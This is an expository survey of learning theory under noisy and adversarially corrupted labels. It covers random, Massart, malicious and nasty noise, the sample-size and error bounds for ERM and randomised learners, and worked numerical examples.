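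The improvement is large even when many labels are wrong. With η = 1/4, earlier bounds based only on the noisy error of f gave an excess error of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. The new bound is roughly the square of that, or d/n. For n = 10,000d, the bound on the excess error drops from 1% to 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The difficulty depends on how far the flip rates are from 1/2. Tsybakov noise, a weaker condition, lets them come arbitrarily close to 1/2 as long as inputs with such rates are rare. For example, let D be uniform between 0 and 1, with a true threshold of 0.50 and flip probability 1/2 − |x − 0.50|, which falls from 1/2 at the threshold to 0 at the two ends. A threshold that is off by r has clean error r but excess noisy error only r². The general theorem of Massart and Nédélec bounds the excess noisy error of ERM here by order n^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.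 That is better than n^(−1/2), but it bounds clean error only by order n^(−1/3), so reaching clean error ε may take on the order of 1/ε³ examples.

### Lower bounds and the logarithm

No learner can do much better than these bounds. Hans Simon proved that some distributions require at least order d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples, and Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur proved the same for ln(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²). The hard cases for clean data explain both terms. With noisy labels, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² examples of a rare shattered input to determine its label, instead of one. To decide between two classifiers that disagree only on a region of probability about ε, it needs about ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2η)² examples from that region, where one clean example was enough.

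Massart and Nédélec proved a lower bound on excess noisy error that matches the upper bound except for the logarithm. They also showed that for halfspaces in two or more dimensions, no learner can avoid the logarithm when flip rates can be as high as a fixed η > 0. This second bound contains an extra factor of 2η, so it is zero for clean data, where the support vector machine has an error bound without the logarithm.

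Thresholds and intervals show how noise can make the logarithm appear. Berend, Kontorovich and colleagues (2020), in *On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design*, study both classes on a fixed row of inputs with random flips. For thresholds, start with the cut-off in the correct place and move it to the right, one input at a time. Each correct label it passes adds a training mistake, and each flipped label removes one. The number of mistakes is therefore a random walk that tends upwards, and ERM picks its lowest point. Berend and colleagues calculate that the last visit to the lowest point comes after an average of

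η(3 − 4η)/(1 − 2η)²

steps. This is 1.2 inputs at η = 0.2 and 14 at η = 0.4. The same holds to the left of the true cut-off, so ERM mislabels on average at most 2.4 or 28 of the training inputs, however large n is. No logarithm appears.

With intervals, ERM can choose one that does not touch the true interval, which Berend and colleagues call a phantom. Among many inputs with true label 0, a long run of flipped labels is likely to occur somewhere, and an interval around it can make fewer errors on the sample than a short true interval. At η = 0.2, for large n, a phantom almost certainly appears if the true interval contains fewer than about 1.2 ln n inputs, and almost certainly does not if it contains more than about 4.5 ln n. For a million inputs, these limits are about 17 and 62. ERM can therefore entirely miss an interval with a share of order (ln n)/n of the inputs. The star number, which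 determines whether every ERM rule avoids the logarithm on clean data, also distinguishes thresholds, where it is 2, from intervals, where it is infinite.

### Estimating an unknown noise rate

All these sample sizes depend on η, which the learner may not know. Angluin and Laird gave a procedure that finds an upper bound when C is finite and contains f. It tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. The r-th guess is 1/2 − 2^−(r+1). In Diochnos's version, round r works as follows:

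1. Draw at least 2^(2r+3)·ln(2^(r+1)·|C|/δ) new examples.
2. Find the lowest mistake rate of any classifier in C on these examples.
3. If this rate is below the guess minus 2^−(r+2), stop and return the guess. Otherwise go on to the next round.

The sample in round r is large enough that every mistake rate is within 2^−(r+2) of its noisy error, except with probability δ/2^r. These failure probabilities add up to at most δ over all rounds. If no failure occurs, the procedure cannot stop while its guess is below η. The lowest noisy error in C is η, so every mistake rate is above η − 2^−(r+2), and so above the stopping level. The procedure must stop once the guess exceeds η by 2^−(r+1), because the mistake rate of f is then low enough. This happens within 1 + ⌈log₂(1/(1 − 2η))⌉ rounds.

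For the disjunctions with η = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the first round uses 584 examples and stops if some disjunction has a mistake rate below 0.125, which is unlikely when even the target is wrong about 20% of the time. The second round uses 2,425 examples and stops if some rate is below 0.3125, so it returns 3/8. Using 3/8 instead of 0.2 raises the disagreement-region bound from 937 examples to 5,395. Diochnos proves that the returned value is always at least a quarter as far from 1/2 as η is, so the sample size grows by a factor of at most 16.

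The procedure could return a tighter upper bound on η. When it stops, the lowest mistake rate plus 2^−(r+2) is also an upper bound, and the stopping rule guarantees that this bound is below the returned guess. If the lowest rate in the second round is 0.20, this bound is 0.2625, and 1,495 examples are enough for ε = 0.1.

The same procedure can give misleading results under Massart noise, because the noisy error of f is the average flip rate, while the sample sizes depend on the maximum. If a tenth of the inputs have flip rate 0.4 and the rest have flip rate 0, the average is 0.04 but the maximum is 0.4.

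### When ERM is too slow

Everything so far assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. This is easy for some classes. For example, if each rule in the class depends only on how many attributes an input has, the learner can group the examples by that number and take the majority label in each group.

Angluin and Laird proved that ERM is NP-hard for conjunctions, which output 1 only if the input has all of certain attributes. An efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve many problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They give each of the v points its own attribute. For each point, they add one example with label 1 that lacks only that point's attribute. For each link, they add v + 1 copies of an example with label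 0 that lacks only the attributes of its two ends.

A conjunction that includes the attribute of at least one end of every link gets all the label-0 examples right, and it makes one mistake on a label-1 example for each attribute it includes. Missing a link causes v + 1 mistakes, more than including every attribute does. The smallest number of mistakes is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover. In a triangle, two points touch all three links, so the best conjunction makes two mistakes. The same result holds for disjunctions if we exchange present and absent attributes and swap the two labels. A computer can check all the disjunctions over 20 attributes, but there are far too many to check over 200.

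Those samples are not the result of random flips, however, and a learner doesn't have to use ERM. For a disjunction over k attributes, it can examine each attribute separately. Call the probability that an input has the attribute but its correct label is 0 the attribute's harm. Attributes in the target have no harm. If the learner keeps only attributes whose harm is at most ε/k, it keeps all those in the target, and the others cause clean error at most ε in total. The labels are noisy, but the probability of seeing the attribute together with a label 0 is

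η·P(attribute present) + (1 − 2η)·harm,

so the learner can solve for the harm. It estimates k quantities and never searches through 2^k rules. Diochnos describes an algorithm of this kind for conjunctions. In exchange, it needs a larger sample, because each estimate must be accurate to within about (1 − 2η)ε/k.

Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned this idea into a general method. A statistical query asks for the probability that a random labelled example has some property, and the answer may be off by a small tolerance. Let A be the probability that (x, f(x)) has the property, and B the probability that (x, 1 − f(x)) has it. With noisy labels, the learner observes (1 − η)A + ηB. The sum A + B involves both possible labels for each input, so the learner can estimate it without knowing which is correct. From these two numbers it can calculate

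A = (observed probability − η(A + B)) / (1 − 2η).

Any algorithm that learns efficiently from statistical queries therefore also learns efficiently under random flips at any rate below 1/2. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies the estimation error, so the sample size again includes the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². The formula requires the value of η, but a learner that has only an upper bound can try many values and keep the classifier with the fewest mistakes on new noisy examples, because random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers by error rate. Servedio notes that many known efficient algorithms for clean data, including one for halfspaces, have a version that uses only statistical queries.

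Parity functions are the main exception. A parity function picks some of k attributes and outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of them. With clean labels, each example is a linear equation about which attributes belong to the target, and a computer can solve these equations quickly. Noise makes an unknown subset of the equations wrong. Statistical queries do not help. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so almost every query gives nearly the same answer for all of them.

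The difficulty in learning noisy parity is computational. With 1,000 attributes, uniformly distributed inputs and η = 0.2, the disagreement-region bound shows that 7,735 examples are enough to identify the target with 95% probability, but ERM would have to search through 2^1000 functions. The fastest algorithm in Servedio's 2025 survey takes 2^O(k/log k) steps for k attributes. In November 2026, Diochnos still described noisy parity as a central open problem that is widely believed to be hard. Several cryptographic constructions depend on its hardness.

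### Halfspaces under Massart noise

Kearns's correction requires a single known flip rate, so it does not work for Massart noise. For decades, no one knew whether an efficient algorithm could learn halfspaces under Massart noise. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm whose noisy error is at most η + ε. If running time is ignored, ERM can come within ε of the noisy error of f. That error is the average of η(x), which may be far below η.

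When every flip rate equals η, the two guarantees are the same. Noisy error at most η + ε then means clean error at most ε/(1 − 2η), so reaching η + ε is equivalent to approximating the target, up to a rescaling of ε, as *Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* notes. Under Massart noise, the efficient guarantee of η + ε can be very weak. Suppose η = 0.2, and 1% of the inputs have that flip rate while all others have correct labels. The noisy error of f is 0.002, but a classifier that is wrong on 19.8% of all inputs, all outside the noisy 1%, has noisy error 0.2 and so meets the guarantee for every ε.

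Learning efficiently takes a larger sample. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all inputs have length at most 1 and that none lies within distance γ of the true boundary. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its algorithm, the Perspectron, reaches noisy error η + ε with 1/(γ²ε²) examples, while the best earlier efficient algorithm that outputs a halfspace needed 1/(γ⁴ε³). For γ = ε = 0.1, these bounds give ten thousand examples instead of ten million. The new bound matches the best one known for efficient algorithms when all flip rates are equal.

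The Perspectron keeps a vector w, predicts the sign of w·x, and adjusts w after each example. It moves w towards the prediction with weight 2η if the label agrees with it, and away with weight 2(1 − η) if the label disagrees. On an input where the prediction is correct and the flip rate is exactly η, these moves cancel on average, since (1 − η)·2η = η·2(1 − η). Where the prediction is wrong, the average move corrects it. Each step is also divided by |w·x| + γ, which gives more weight to inputs near the current boundary, while the γ limits the size of any single step.

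*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) reports that, with no limit on running time, learning margin halfspaces under Massart noise takes essentially as many examples as learning them from clean data, provided η stays away from 1/2. That number grows with 1/ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that every efficient statistical-query algorithm needs a number that grows with 1/ε², even when all flip rates are equal. The disagreement-region argument removed that extra factor of 1/ε, and requiring a fast algorithm seems to bring it back. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cite strong evidence that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can improve the error bound from η + ε to the noisy error of f plus ε.

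Assumptions about the inputs can get around this second barrier. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm that reaches nearly the noisy error of f when the inputs are Gaussian. The algorithm first tests whether the sample is consistent with its assumptions, and it may reject the sample instead of outputting a classifier. If the assumptions hold, it accepts with high probability. Whether or not they hold, it is unlikely to accept and then output a classifier whose error is much larger than the noisy error of f. For a fixed η, the number of examples it uses is the dimension raised to a power that can grow as fast as ln³(1/ε). ERM would need a number of examples roughly proportional to the dimension, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently on such data.

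## Labels changed by an adversary

If an adversary can flip only randomly selected labels, ERM needs no more examples than it does when the flips themselves are random. If the adversary also selects those labels, ERM's clean error can stay near 2η no matter how large the sample is.

### When chance picks the positions

Under malicious classification noise, coin tosses select examples, and the adversary decides whether to flip each selected example's label. These decisions can make the examples dependent, so neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the swap argument applies directly. Robert Sloan proved that the Angluin–Laird sample size for random flips is still enough for ERM if C is finite and contains f.

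The proof, as Diochnos presents it, starts with a sample the learner never sees, in which the adversary flips every label it is allowed to flip. The inputs and coin tosses don't depend on the adversary's decisions, so this sample has exactly the distribution of a sample with random flips. With probability at least 1 − δ, f therefore makes fewer mistakes on it than any classifier with clean error ε or more.

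Restoring the labels that the adversary chose to leave alone gives the sample the learner sees. Each restored label removes one of f's mistakes. It also removes a mistake from any classifier that agrees with f on that input and adds one to any classifier that disagrees. The number of mistakes another classifier makes, minus the number f makes, therefore stays the same or grows by two, so ERM still cannot choose a bad classifier.

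In one example, the true classifier f has threshold 0.50, a rival has threshold 0.70, and the inputs are 0.12, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.91. The coin lands heads for 0.30 and 0.61, so the adversary may flip those two labels. If it flips both, f makes two mistakes and the rival makes three, on 0.30, 0.55 and 0.66. If it flips only the label of 0.61, f makes one mistake and the rival makes two. If it flips only the label of 0.30, f makes one and the rival makes four.

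Diochnos calls the name "malicious" slightly paradoxical, since this adversary leaves the learner with fewer wrong labels than random flips at the same rate. Choosing which labels to change gives the adversary no advantage, because every label it leaves unchanged helps f at least as much as it helps any rival.

The argument uses only the fact that f makes fewer errors than every bad classifier on the fully flipped sample, so it also works with the disagreement-region bound, which grows with 1/ε. For the 2^20 disjunctions with η = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 937 examples are enough against this adversary too. The argument also holds for the bound for infinite classes. Massart noise needed no larger sample because it is the special case in which the adversary, after heads, flips the label of x with probability η(x)/η.

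An adversary does change two things. First, C has to contain f, as with Massart noise, because only f is certain to match every restored label. Second, the learner can no longer estimate η from the data, so it has to be given an upper bound. The Angluin–Laird procedure uses the lowest mistake rate in C, and an adversary can keep that rate at zero by flipping no labels while the procedure runs. The procedure then returns its first guess, 1/4. If the real η is 0.4, a learner that uses this value draws 1,349 examples for the disjunctions when the guarantee requires 8,430.

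### When the adversary picks the positions

An adversary with a label-flipping budget sees the whole clean sample and then flips any ηn labels. Restoring labels no longer helps the proof, because that step starts from a sample whose labels were flipped at random.

In the earlier example of 1,000 evenly spread inputs with a true threshold of 0.50, an adversary with 50 flips moved the learned threshold to 0.54. A better attack flips the 50 labels between 0.55 and 0.60 and leaves those between 0.50 and 0.55 unchanged. The true threshold then makes 50 mistakes, all on the flipped labels. A threshold at 0.60 also makes 50, all on the unchanged labels between 0.50 and 0.55, and every threshold in between makes more. ERM may therefore choose 0.60, which has a clean error of 10%, although only 5% of the labels are wrong.

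ERM can't do much worse than this. The proof swaps the clean examples, which the learner never sees in full, with a second sample, and counts the corrupted labels separately. It can't swap the corrupted examples because the adversary chose the labels by looking at the training half.

The target f disagrees with the training labels only where they were flipped, so it makes at most ηn training mistakes. ERM picks a classifier h that makes no more training mistakes than f. Wherever h and f disagree on a training input, one of them must be wrong about its label, so they disagree on at most 2ηn training inputs. This bound holds for any sample and any choice of flips. Goldwasser and colleagues use the same count in their analysis of noisy labels.

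The second step concerns clean data only. Attach the correct labels to the training inputs and draw a clean second sample. All 2n examples are independent, so the multiplicative bound applies. With high probability, every classifier in C disagrees with f on less than

(1 + α)·(its rate of disagreement with f on the training inputs) + ε

of the second sample. The adversary's flips can steer ERM towards a bad classifier, but they cannot take it outside C, and the bound already covers all of C. It would hold even if the adversary had seen the second sample as well.

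Putting the steps together, ERM makes mistakes on less than a fraction 2η(1 + α) + ε of a clean second sample.

Take η = 0.01, d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 1. The adversary can flip 1,000 labels, so h disagrees with f on at most 2,000 training inputs, or 2%, which the factor 1 + α doubles to 4%. For ε, we use the rough count Π(2n) ≤ (2n)^d from Goldwasser and colleagues. With α = 1, the published bound fails with probability at most Π(2n)·e^(−2εn/9), so we need

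ε = (9/(2n))·(10 ln 200,000 + ln 20) = 0.0056.

The total is about 4.6%. The additive swap bound would give a higher figure, about 11.5%, because its allowance for chance does not shrink when mistakes are rare.

Much of the 4.6% comes from choosing α = 1. With α = 0.235, the better exponent (4α in place of 2α) and the count (2en/d)^d, the bound drops to 3.1%. With ten million examples and a smaller α, it drops to 2.1%. More data can bring the bound as close to 2η as we like, but never below it.

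Goldwasser and colleagues also quote a more general form of the multiplicative bound on the clean error. It replaces the factor of 2 on the training rate with 1/(1 − γ), for any γ between 0 and 1, and the failure probability is at most 8Π(2n)·e^(−γ²εn/4). In the worked case, setting γ = 0.377 gives a clean error of at most about 3.2%.

For comparison, suppose 1% of the labels flip at random. The first step of the proof for infinite classes shows that, with probability at least 0.975, ERM disagrees with f on at most 65 of the 100,000 training inputs. Sloan's argument gives the same limit for an adversary who decides whether to flip labels but can't choose their positions. If the adversary can choose the positions, the limit rises to 2,000.

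### An attack that doubles the damage

Diochnos gives an example in which every version of ERM fails, however it breaks ties. The class consists of the symmetric Boolean functions over k yes/no attributes, whose output depends only on how many attributes an input has. The inputs fall into k + 1 layers, one for each count from 0 to k, and ERM gives each layer its majority label.

The adversary can therefore make ERM mislabel a layer by flipping just over half of that layer's labels. It does this to layers with a total probability slightly above ε, which changes little more than a fraction ε/2 of the sample's labels. ERM then gets all of these layers wrong, so its clean error is at least ε.

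Let k = 100, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.055, with uniformly distributed inputs. The layers with 50 and 42 attributes have probabilities of about 7.96% and 2.23%, which add up to 10.2%. In a sample of 133,000, about 13,550 inputs lie in these two layers. The adversary needs to flip about 6,780 labels and can flip up to 7,315. ERM then outputs a classifier that is wrong on 10.2% of all inputs, even though at most 5.5% of the training labels are wrong. On the training data, this classifier makes between two and four fewer mistakes than f.

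The budget η can be as close to ε/2 as we like. Suppose η = ε/2 + ξ, with ξ > 0 small, and let the adversary add layers one at a time until their total probability reaches ε. The largest layer has probability of order 1/√k, so every layer has probability below 2ξ when k is large enough. The total then stays below ε + 2ξ = 2η, so if the sample is large, the adversary can change a majority of the labels in every chosen layer without exceeding the budget.

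In this example, a large sample helps the adversary. It must change slightly more than half the labels in each chosen layer, and the share of the sample in those layers varies by chance, so with few examples its budget may be too small. Diochnos derives a sample size at which the attack succeeds with probability 1 − δ. For the two layers and δ = 0.05, this size is about 133,000, and any larger sample also works.

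### What a different learner can gain

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that the factor 2 applies to every learner that outputs a deterministic classifier (one that always gives the same input the same label), not just to ERM. The lower bound goes back to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. Suppose two classifiers in C disagree only on an input x*, which has probability just under 2η. Whichever is the target, the adversary can flip half of the labels at x*, so the learner sees the same even mixture of 0s and 1s. A deterministic classifier must give x* one label, and if the other is correct, its clean error is nearly 2η.

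A randomised classifier can label x* by tossing a fair coin each time. It is then wrong about x* half the time under either target, and its clean error is just under η. No learner can guarantee a lower clean error, because its error probabilities at x* under the two targets add up to 1.

Blanc proves that randomised classifiers can achieve error within ε of η for every class C of finite VC dimension. The proof seeks a single randomised classifier h such that, for every c in C, h disagrees with c on the training inputs at most as often as c disagrees with the training labels, plus a small allowance. The target f is in C and disagrees with at most ηn labels, so h disagrees with f on at most about ηn training inputs, on average over h's coin tosses. The bound for ERM was 2ηn because it added the mistakes of f to those of h, whereas this condition compares h with f directly.

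To see why such an h exists, suppose first that c is drawn from a probability distribution over C that the learner knows. The learner can answer with a weighted majority vote under that distribution. If 70% of the weight gives an input the label 1, the vote disagrees with c on that input with probability 30%. The training label disagrees with c with probability 30% or 70%, so the vote is at least as likely as the label to agree with c, even if the adversary has flipped the label. The learner therefore has a good answer for every known distribution. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it also has a single randomised answer that is good against every c.

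A vote over the whole distribution may be too complex to generalise from the sample. Blanc therefore uses votes of about 1/ε² classifiers, which have a VC dimension of order d/ε², up to logarithms. Generalising to within ε requires another factor of 1/ε², so the learner needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, ignoring logarithms and δ, to reach clean error η + ε. Order d/ε examples are enough to reach 1.01η + ε. The swap argument is used exactly as it was for ERM, to prove a bound on the hidden clean sample that holds for all these votes simultaneously.

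The learner can also find h without searching through all distributions, by running ERM about 1/ε² times on reweighted data. Each run finds the classifier in C for which the condition fails most badly, and the learner then shifts its distribution towards that classifier.

The votes must be able to produce classifiers outside C. Consider ten equally likely inputs and the class C of classifiers that output 1 on exactly one of them. The adversary sets every label to 0, which changes about a tenth of them, so η = 0.1. The sample then gives no information about the target. If the learner must choose a classifier from C, even at random, for some target it picks the wrong one at least 90% of the time. Each wrong choice has clean error 0.2, so the expected error is at least 0.18. The classifier that always outputs 0 is outside C and has clean error 0.1. In general, Blanc shows that learners restricted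 to mixtures of classifiers in C cannot guarantee an expected error below 2η(1 − η).

In practice, the classifier often does not need to be randomized. The lower bound for deterministic classifiers depends on an input that appears repeatedly. Blanc shows that if no single input has much probability, the learner can choose each input's label at random once, keep it fixed, and have nearly the same error. The symmetric functions over 100 attributes meet this condition because every input has probability 2^−100. Within the two attacked layers, a learner could label a random half of the inputs 0 and the rest 1. It would then be wrong on about 5.1% of all inputs instead of 10.2%. ERM cannot choose this classifier because it is not a symmetric function.

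### Comparison with the agnostic guarantee

ERM's agnostic guarantee, a noisy error within ε of the lowest in C, also holds against an adversary that must choose its corruption before the sample is drawn. The adversary replaces f with a labelling rule g, possibly random, that disagrees with f with probability at most η. The learner then receives independent examples labelled by g. We can swap these examples directly, corrupted labels included, without a hidden clean sample.

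Seeing the sample first gives the adversary little extra power. Blanc cites a recent result that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time. One can turn a learner that handles a corrupted rule into one that handles a label-flipping budget, but the new learner needs a larger sample and has a slightly higher failure probability.

The agnostic guarantee is consistent with the factor 2 because it bounds the noisy error, which counts disagreements with g. The target f has noisy error at most η, so ERM reaches noisy error η + ε without randomised votes. Clean error counts disagreements with f, and f and g may disagree on a further fraction η of inputs, so the guarantee for clean error is only 2η + ε.

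At the input x* from the lower bound, half the labels are 0 and half are 1. Predicting either label, or tossing a coin, therefore gives a noisy error just under η, so ERM is already optimal by this measure. One of the two predictions has clean error 0 and the other nearly 2η, but the learner can't tell from the data which is which. A coin toss has clean error just under η whichever label is correct.

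Noisy error bounds clean error much more tightly when labels are flipped at random. With random flips at rate η, a classifier with noisy error η + ε has clean error at most ε/(1 − 2η), because the wrong labels are spread evenly and cannot favour one classifier over another. If an adversary chooses which fraction η of the labels to change, a classifier with noisy error of exactly η can have any clean error from 0 to 2η. A spam filter trained on these labels can therefore meet the agnostic guarantee and still misclassify twice as much mail as the adversary relabelled.

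## Whole examples replaced by an adversary

An adversary who only flips labels leaves the inputs as D produced them. Under malicious and nasty noise, the adversary can also replace the inputs, so it can use all its corrupted examples on one input that D rarely produces. This imposes a lower bound on the clean error, even when the corrupted positions are chosen at random.

### The Kearns–Li limit

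Suppose D produces only two inputs, u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. Two classifiers in C agree on u, but one labels v as 0 and the other labels it as 1. The noise is malicious at rate η = ε/(1 + ε), and the adversary always supplies v with the wrong label.

An example is clean with probability 1 − η = 1/(1 + ε), and a clean example is v with probability ε. The learner therefore sees v with its correct label with probability ε/(1 + ε), as often as it sees v with the wrong label. With ε = 0.1, the noise rate is 1/11, and 1,100 examples contain on average 900 copies of u, 100 copies of v with label 0 and 100 with label 1. These numbers are the same whichever classifier is the target, so the learner cannot identify the target from a sample of any size.

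Mislabeling v gives a clean error of ε. If the learner labels v correctly with probability 1 − δ under one target, it mislabels v with the same probability under the other, so it cannot guarantee clean error below ε with probability above 1/2. At higher noise rates, the adversary can still use this attack by supplying clean examples some of the time.

Kearns and Li call this the method of induced distributions. The proof picks several targets and gives the adversary a strategy for each, so that the learner's examples have the same distribution in every case. The proof of the 2η lower bound for label-flipping budgets used the same idea. Kearns and Li's own proof needs four inputs, because their learner draws examples with label 1 and label 0 from separate sources and must have small error on each.

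The limit is much lower for a learner that draws only examples with label 1. Suppose the learner must find a conjunction over k attributes, and the target is a single attribute, j. D gives most of the label-1 probability to the input that has every attribute, and divides the remaining ε equally among the k − 1 inputs that lack exactly one attribute other than j. The adversary supplies the input that lacks only j. At a noise rate of about ε/(k − 1), the k inputs that lack one attribute all appear equally often, so the learner cannot tell which of them should have label 0. For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, this takes a noise rate of about 0.5%, compared with 9.1% when the learner sees both labels.

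Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives η/(1 − η), and no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee clean error below this value. The lower bound is 1.01% at η = 0.01 and 11.1% at η = 0.1. Random flips impose no such bound at any rate below 1/2, because most of the labels at every input are still correct. The malicious adversary in the example makes half the labels at v wrong by corrupting one in eleven training examples.

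### How close ERM comes to the floor

Under malicious noise, the target f makes mistakes only on the corrupted examples, of which there are about ηn. ERM chooses a classifier h that makes no more mistakes than f. Even if all of h's mistakes fall on the roughly (1 − η)n clean examples, its mistake rate there is at most about η/(1 − η), which matches the lower bound. The coin tosses choose the clean positions independently of the examples, so the clean examples are still independent draws from D. The swap argument therefore applies to them directly, even if the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing its replacements.

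A nasty adversary chooses which clean examples survive, so the survivors are no longer a fair sample from D. The proof therefore uses the complete clean sample, as it did for label budgets, but it counts disagreements slightly differently because some inputs are missing. Suppose the adversary replaces at most ηn examples. Again f makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted sample, and so does h. Every survivor has its correct label, so h makes a training mistake wherever it disagrees with f on a survivor, which can happen at most ηn times. h and f may also disagree on every example the adversary removed, which adds at most another ηn disagreements.

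The total is 2ηn, and the multiplicative bound then applies to the clean sample and a second clean sample. For η = 0.01, d = 10 and 100,000 examples, it gives 3.1%, the same as for an adversary with a budget of label flips.

Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee error below 2η under nasty noise for any non-trivial class. They also proved that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned to any error ε above 2η from a number of examples polynomial in 1/(ε − 2η) and the usual parameters.

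The two floors differ because a nasty adversary can choose which correct examples to remove. Let η = 0.1 and let v have probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 examples, a malicious adversary leaves about 180 copies of v with the correct label and can add only 100 with the wrong one, so the majority label is right. A nasty adversary starts with 200 correct copies and gives 100 of them the wrong label, which leaves a tie.

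### Sample sizes near the floor

Write the malicious noise rate as η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ, where Δ is the distance from the Kearns–Li limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, an early version of work that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published in 1999, shows that learning to error ε then takes at least order

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples. The first term comes from the input v. Its correct label appears with probability ε(1 − η) and its wrong label with probability η, a difference of (1 + ε)Δ. In n examples the correct label leads by about Δn on average, while the lead varies by chance by about √(εn). The lead is reliable only once n is well above ε/Δ².

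For the second term, we make v slightly rarer, so that its two labels are equally likely. The learner may then have to accept an error of η/(1 − η) on v, so its error on all other inputs can be only about Δ. If D spreads a probability of order Δ over about d of these inputs, and C shatters them, the learner needs order d/Δ examples to see enough of them.

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit on the noise rate is 9.09%. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 1,800 examples at a noise rate of 8% and about 132,000 at 9%. The multiplicative bound gives ERM a sample size of order dε/Δ², up to a logarithm. This depends on Δ in the same way as the first term of the lower bound but has an extra factor of d.

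### What randomised predictions gain

These floors apply to deterministic classifiers. Predicting by coin toss at v halves the error, as it did for label budgets. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that randomised classifiers cannot get the error below ½·η/(1 − η), which is half the deterministic floor. Their learners reached this error only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample size linear in d, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic floor. An earlier version of the paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, gives a learner that needs order d/ε examples, up to logarithms, at noise rates slightly above ε/(1 + ε). The lower bound of ε/Δ² + d/Δ therefore doesn't apply to randomised classifiers.

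Blanc closed the gap in April 2026 with a learner whose error comes within ε of half the floor, using order d/ε² examples. The learner looks for a randomised classifier h that, for every c in C, makes on average at most half as many mistakes on the training examples c gets right as c makes on the whole training set. The target f gets at most about ηn examples wrong, so h averages at most about ηn/2 mistakes on the examples f gets right, which include all the clean ones. Dividing by the number of clean examples, about (1 − η)n, bounds h's error rate on them by about ½·η/(1 − η).

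As with label budgets, the minimax theorem reduces the search to the case where c is drawn from a known distribution over C. Suppose c labels an input 1 with probability p, and h outputs 1 on that input with probability q. The condition requires p(1 − q) ≤ (1 − p)/2 if the training label is 1, and (1 − p)q ≤ p/2 if it is 0. At p = 1/2, both hold only for q = 1/2. When p is at least 2/3, h can always output 1.

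Blanc's rule usually draws seven classifiers from the distribution and takes their majority vote, but with probability 3/19 it uses a single classifier. The rule satisfies both inequalities for every p. Majority votes of seven classifiers have VC dimension of order d, so this learner needs fewer examples than the one for label budgets.

The same learner has error at most 3η/2 + ε under nasty noise, because it makes at most about ηn/2 mistakes on the surviving examples and may be wrong on all ηn that the adversary removed. No learner that has to work for every D can improve on 3η/2.

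To see why, let η = 0.1 and let D give probability 0.1 to an input w, 0.1 to an input z, and the remaining 0.8 to a very large number of rare inputs. C shatters all of them. The adversary mislabels a few copies of w and replaces the rest with mislabeled copies of z. The learner then sees z with both labels equally often, so it can only guess, which gives an expected error of 0.05. In the sample, w now looks like one of the rare inputs. The learner can't tell which of them is mislabeled, so its best choice is to trust all their labels, which adds 0.1 to the error. The total is 0.15, or 3η/2.

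A learner that knows D can detect that w, which should make up a tenth of the sample, has almost vanished. Blanc proves that such a learner can reach η + ε with order d/ε² labelled examples. For each candidate target, it estimates how many examples the adversary must have replaced, using both the labels that disagree with the target and any region with more inputs than expected under D. Order d/ε⁴ clean unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, can replace a full description of D. Nobody yet knows how to reach this error efficiently, even with a fast method for ERM.

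The table gives the lowest error that a learner can approach with enough data, with the value at η = 0.1 in brackets.

| Corruption at rate η | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping budget | 2η (20%) | η (10%) |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) (11.1%) | ½·η/(1 − η) (5.6%) |
| Nasty noise, D unknown | 2η (20%) | 3η/2 (15%) |
| Nasty noise, D known | 2η (20%) | η (10%) |

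ERM achieves every value in the middle column, but Blanc shows that no single learner achieves the randomised values for both label budgets and malicious noise.

### Making an efficient learner tolerate noise

Because ERM can be too slow to run, Kearns and Li give a general method for turning an efficient learner for clean data into an efficient learner for malicious noise. The original learner needs m clean examples to reach clean error ε/8 with probability at least 1/2. If the noise rate is well below 1/m, a sample of m examples probably contains no corruption, and the learner needs no change. The conversion raises the tolerable noise rate to order ln(m)/m.

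The algorithm runs the learner many times, each time on m new examples. At a noise rate of η = ln(m)/m, a run has about ln m corrupted examples on average, but roughly one run in m has none. For m = 1,000, the noise rate is 0.69%, and a run has no corrupted examples with probability about 0.00098. Such a run succeeds at least half the time, so after about 8,400 runs, the probability that none has succeeded is below 2%.

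The learner trained most of the 8,400 classifiers on corrupted data, so it then tests them all on new noisy examples to find a good one. If η is at most ε/8, a classifier with clean error ε/8 disagrees with a noisy example with probability at most ε/4. One with clean error ε or more disagrees with probability at least (1 − η)ε, which is above 3ε/4. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on the test sample is therefore good with high probability. The required size of the test sample grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

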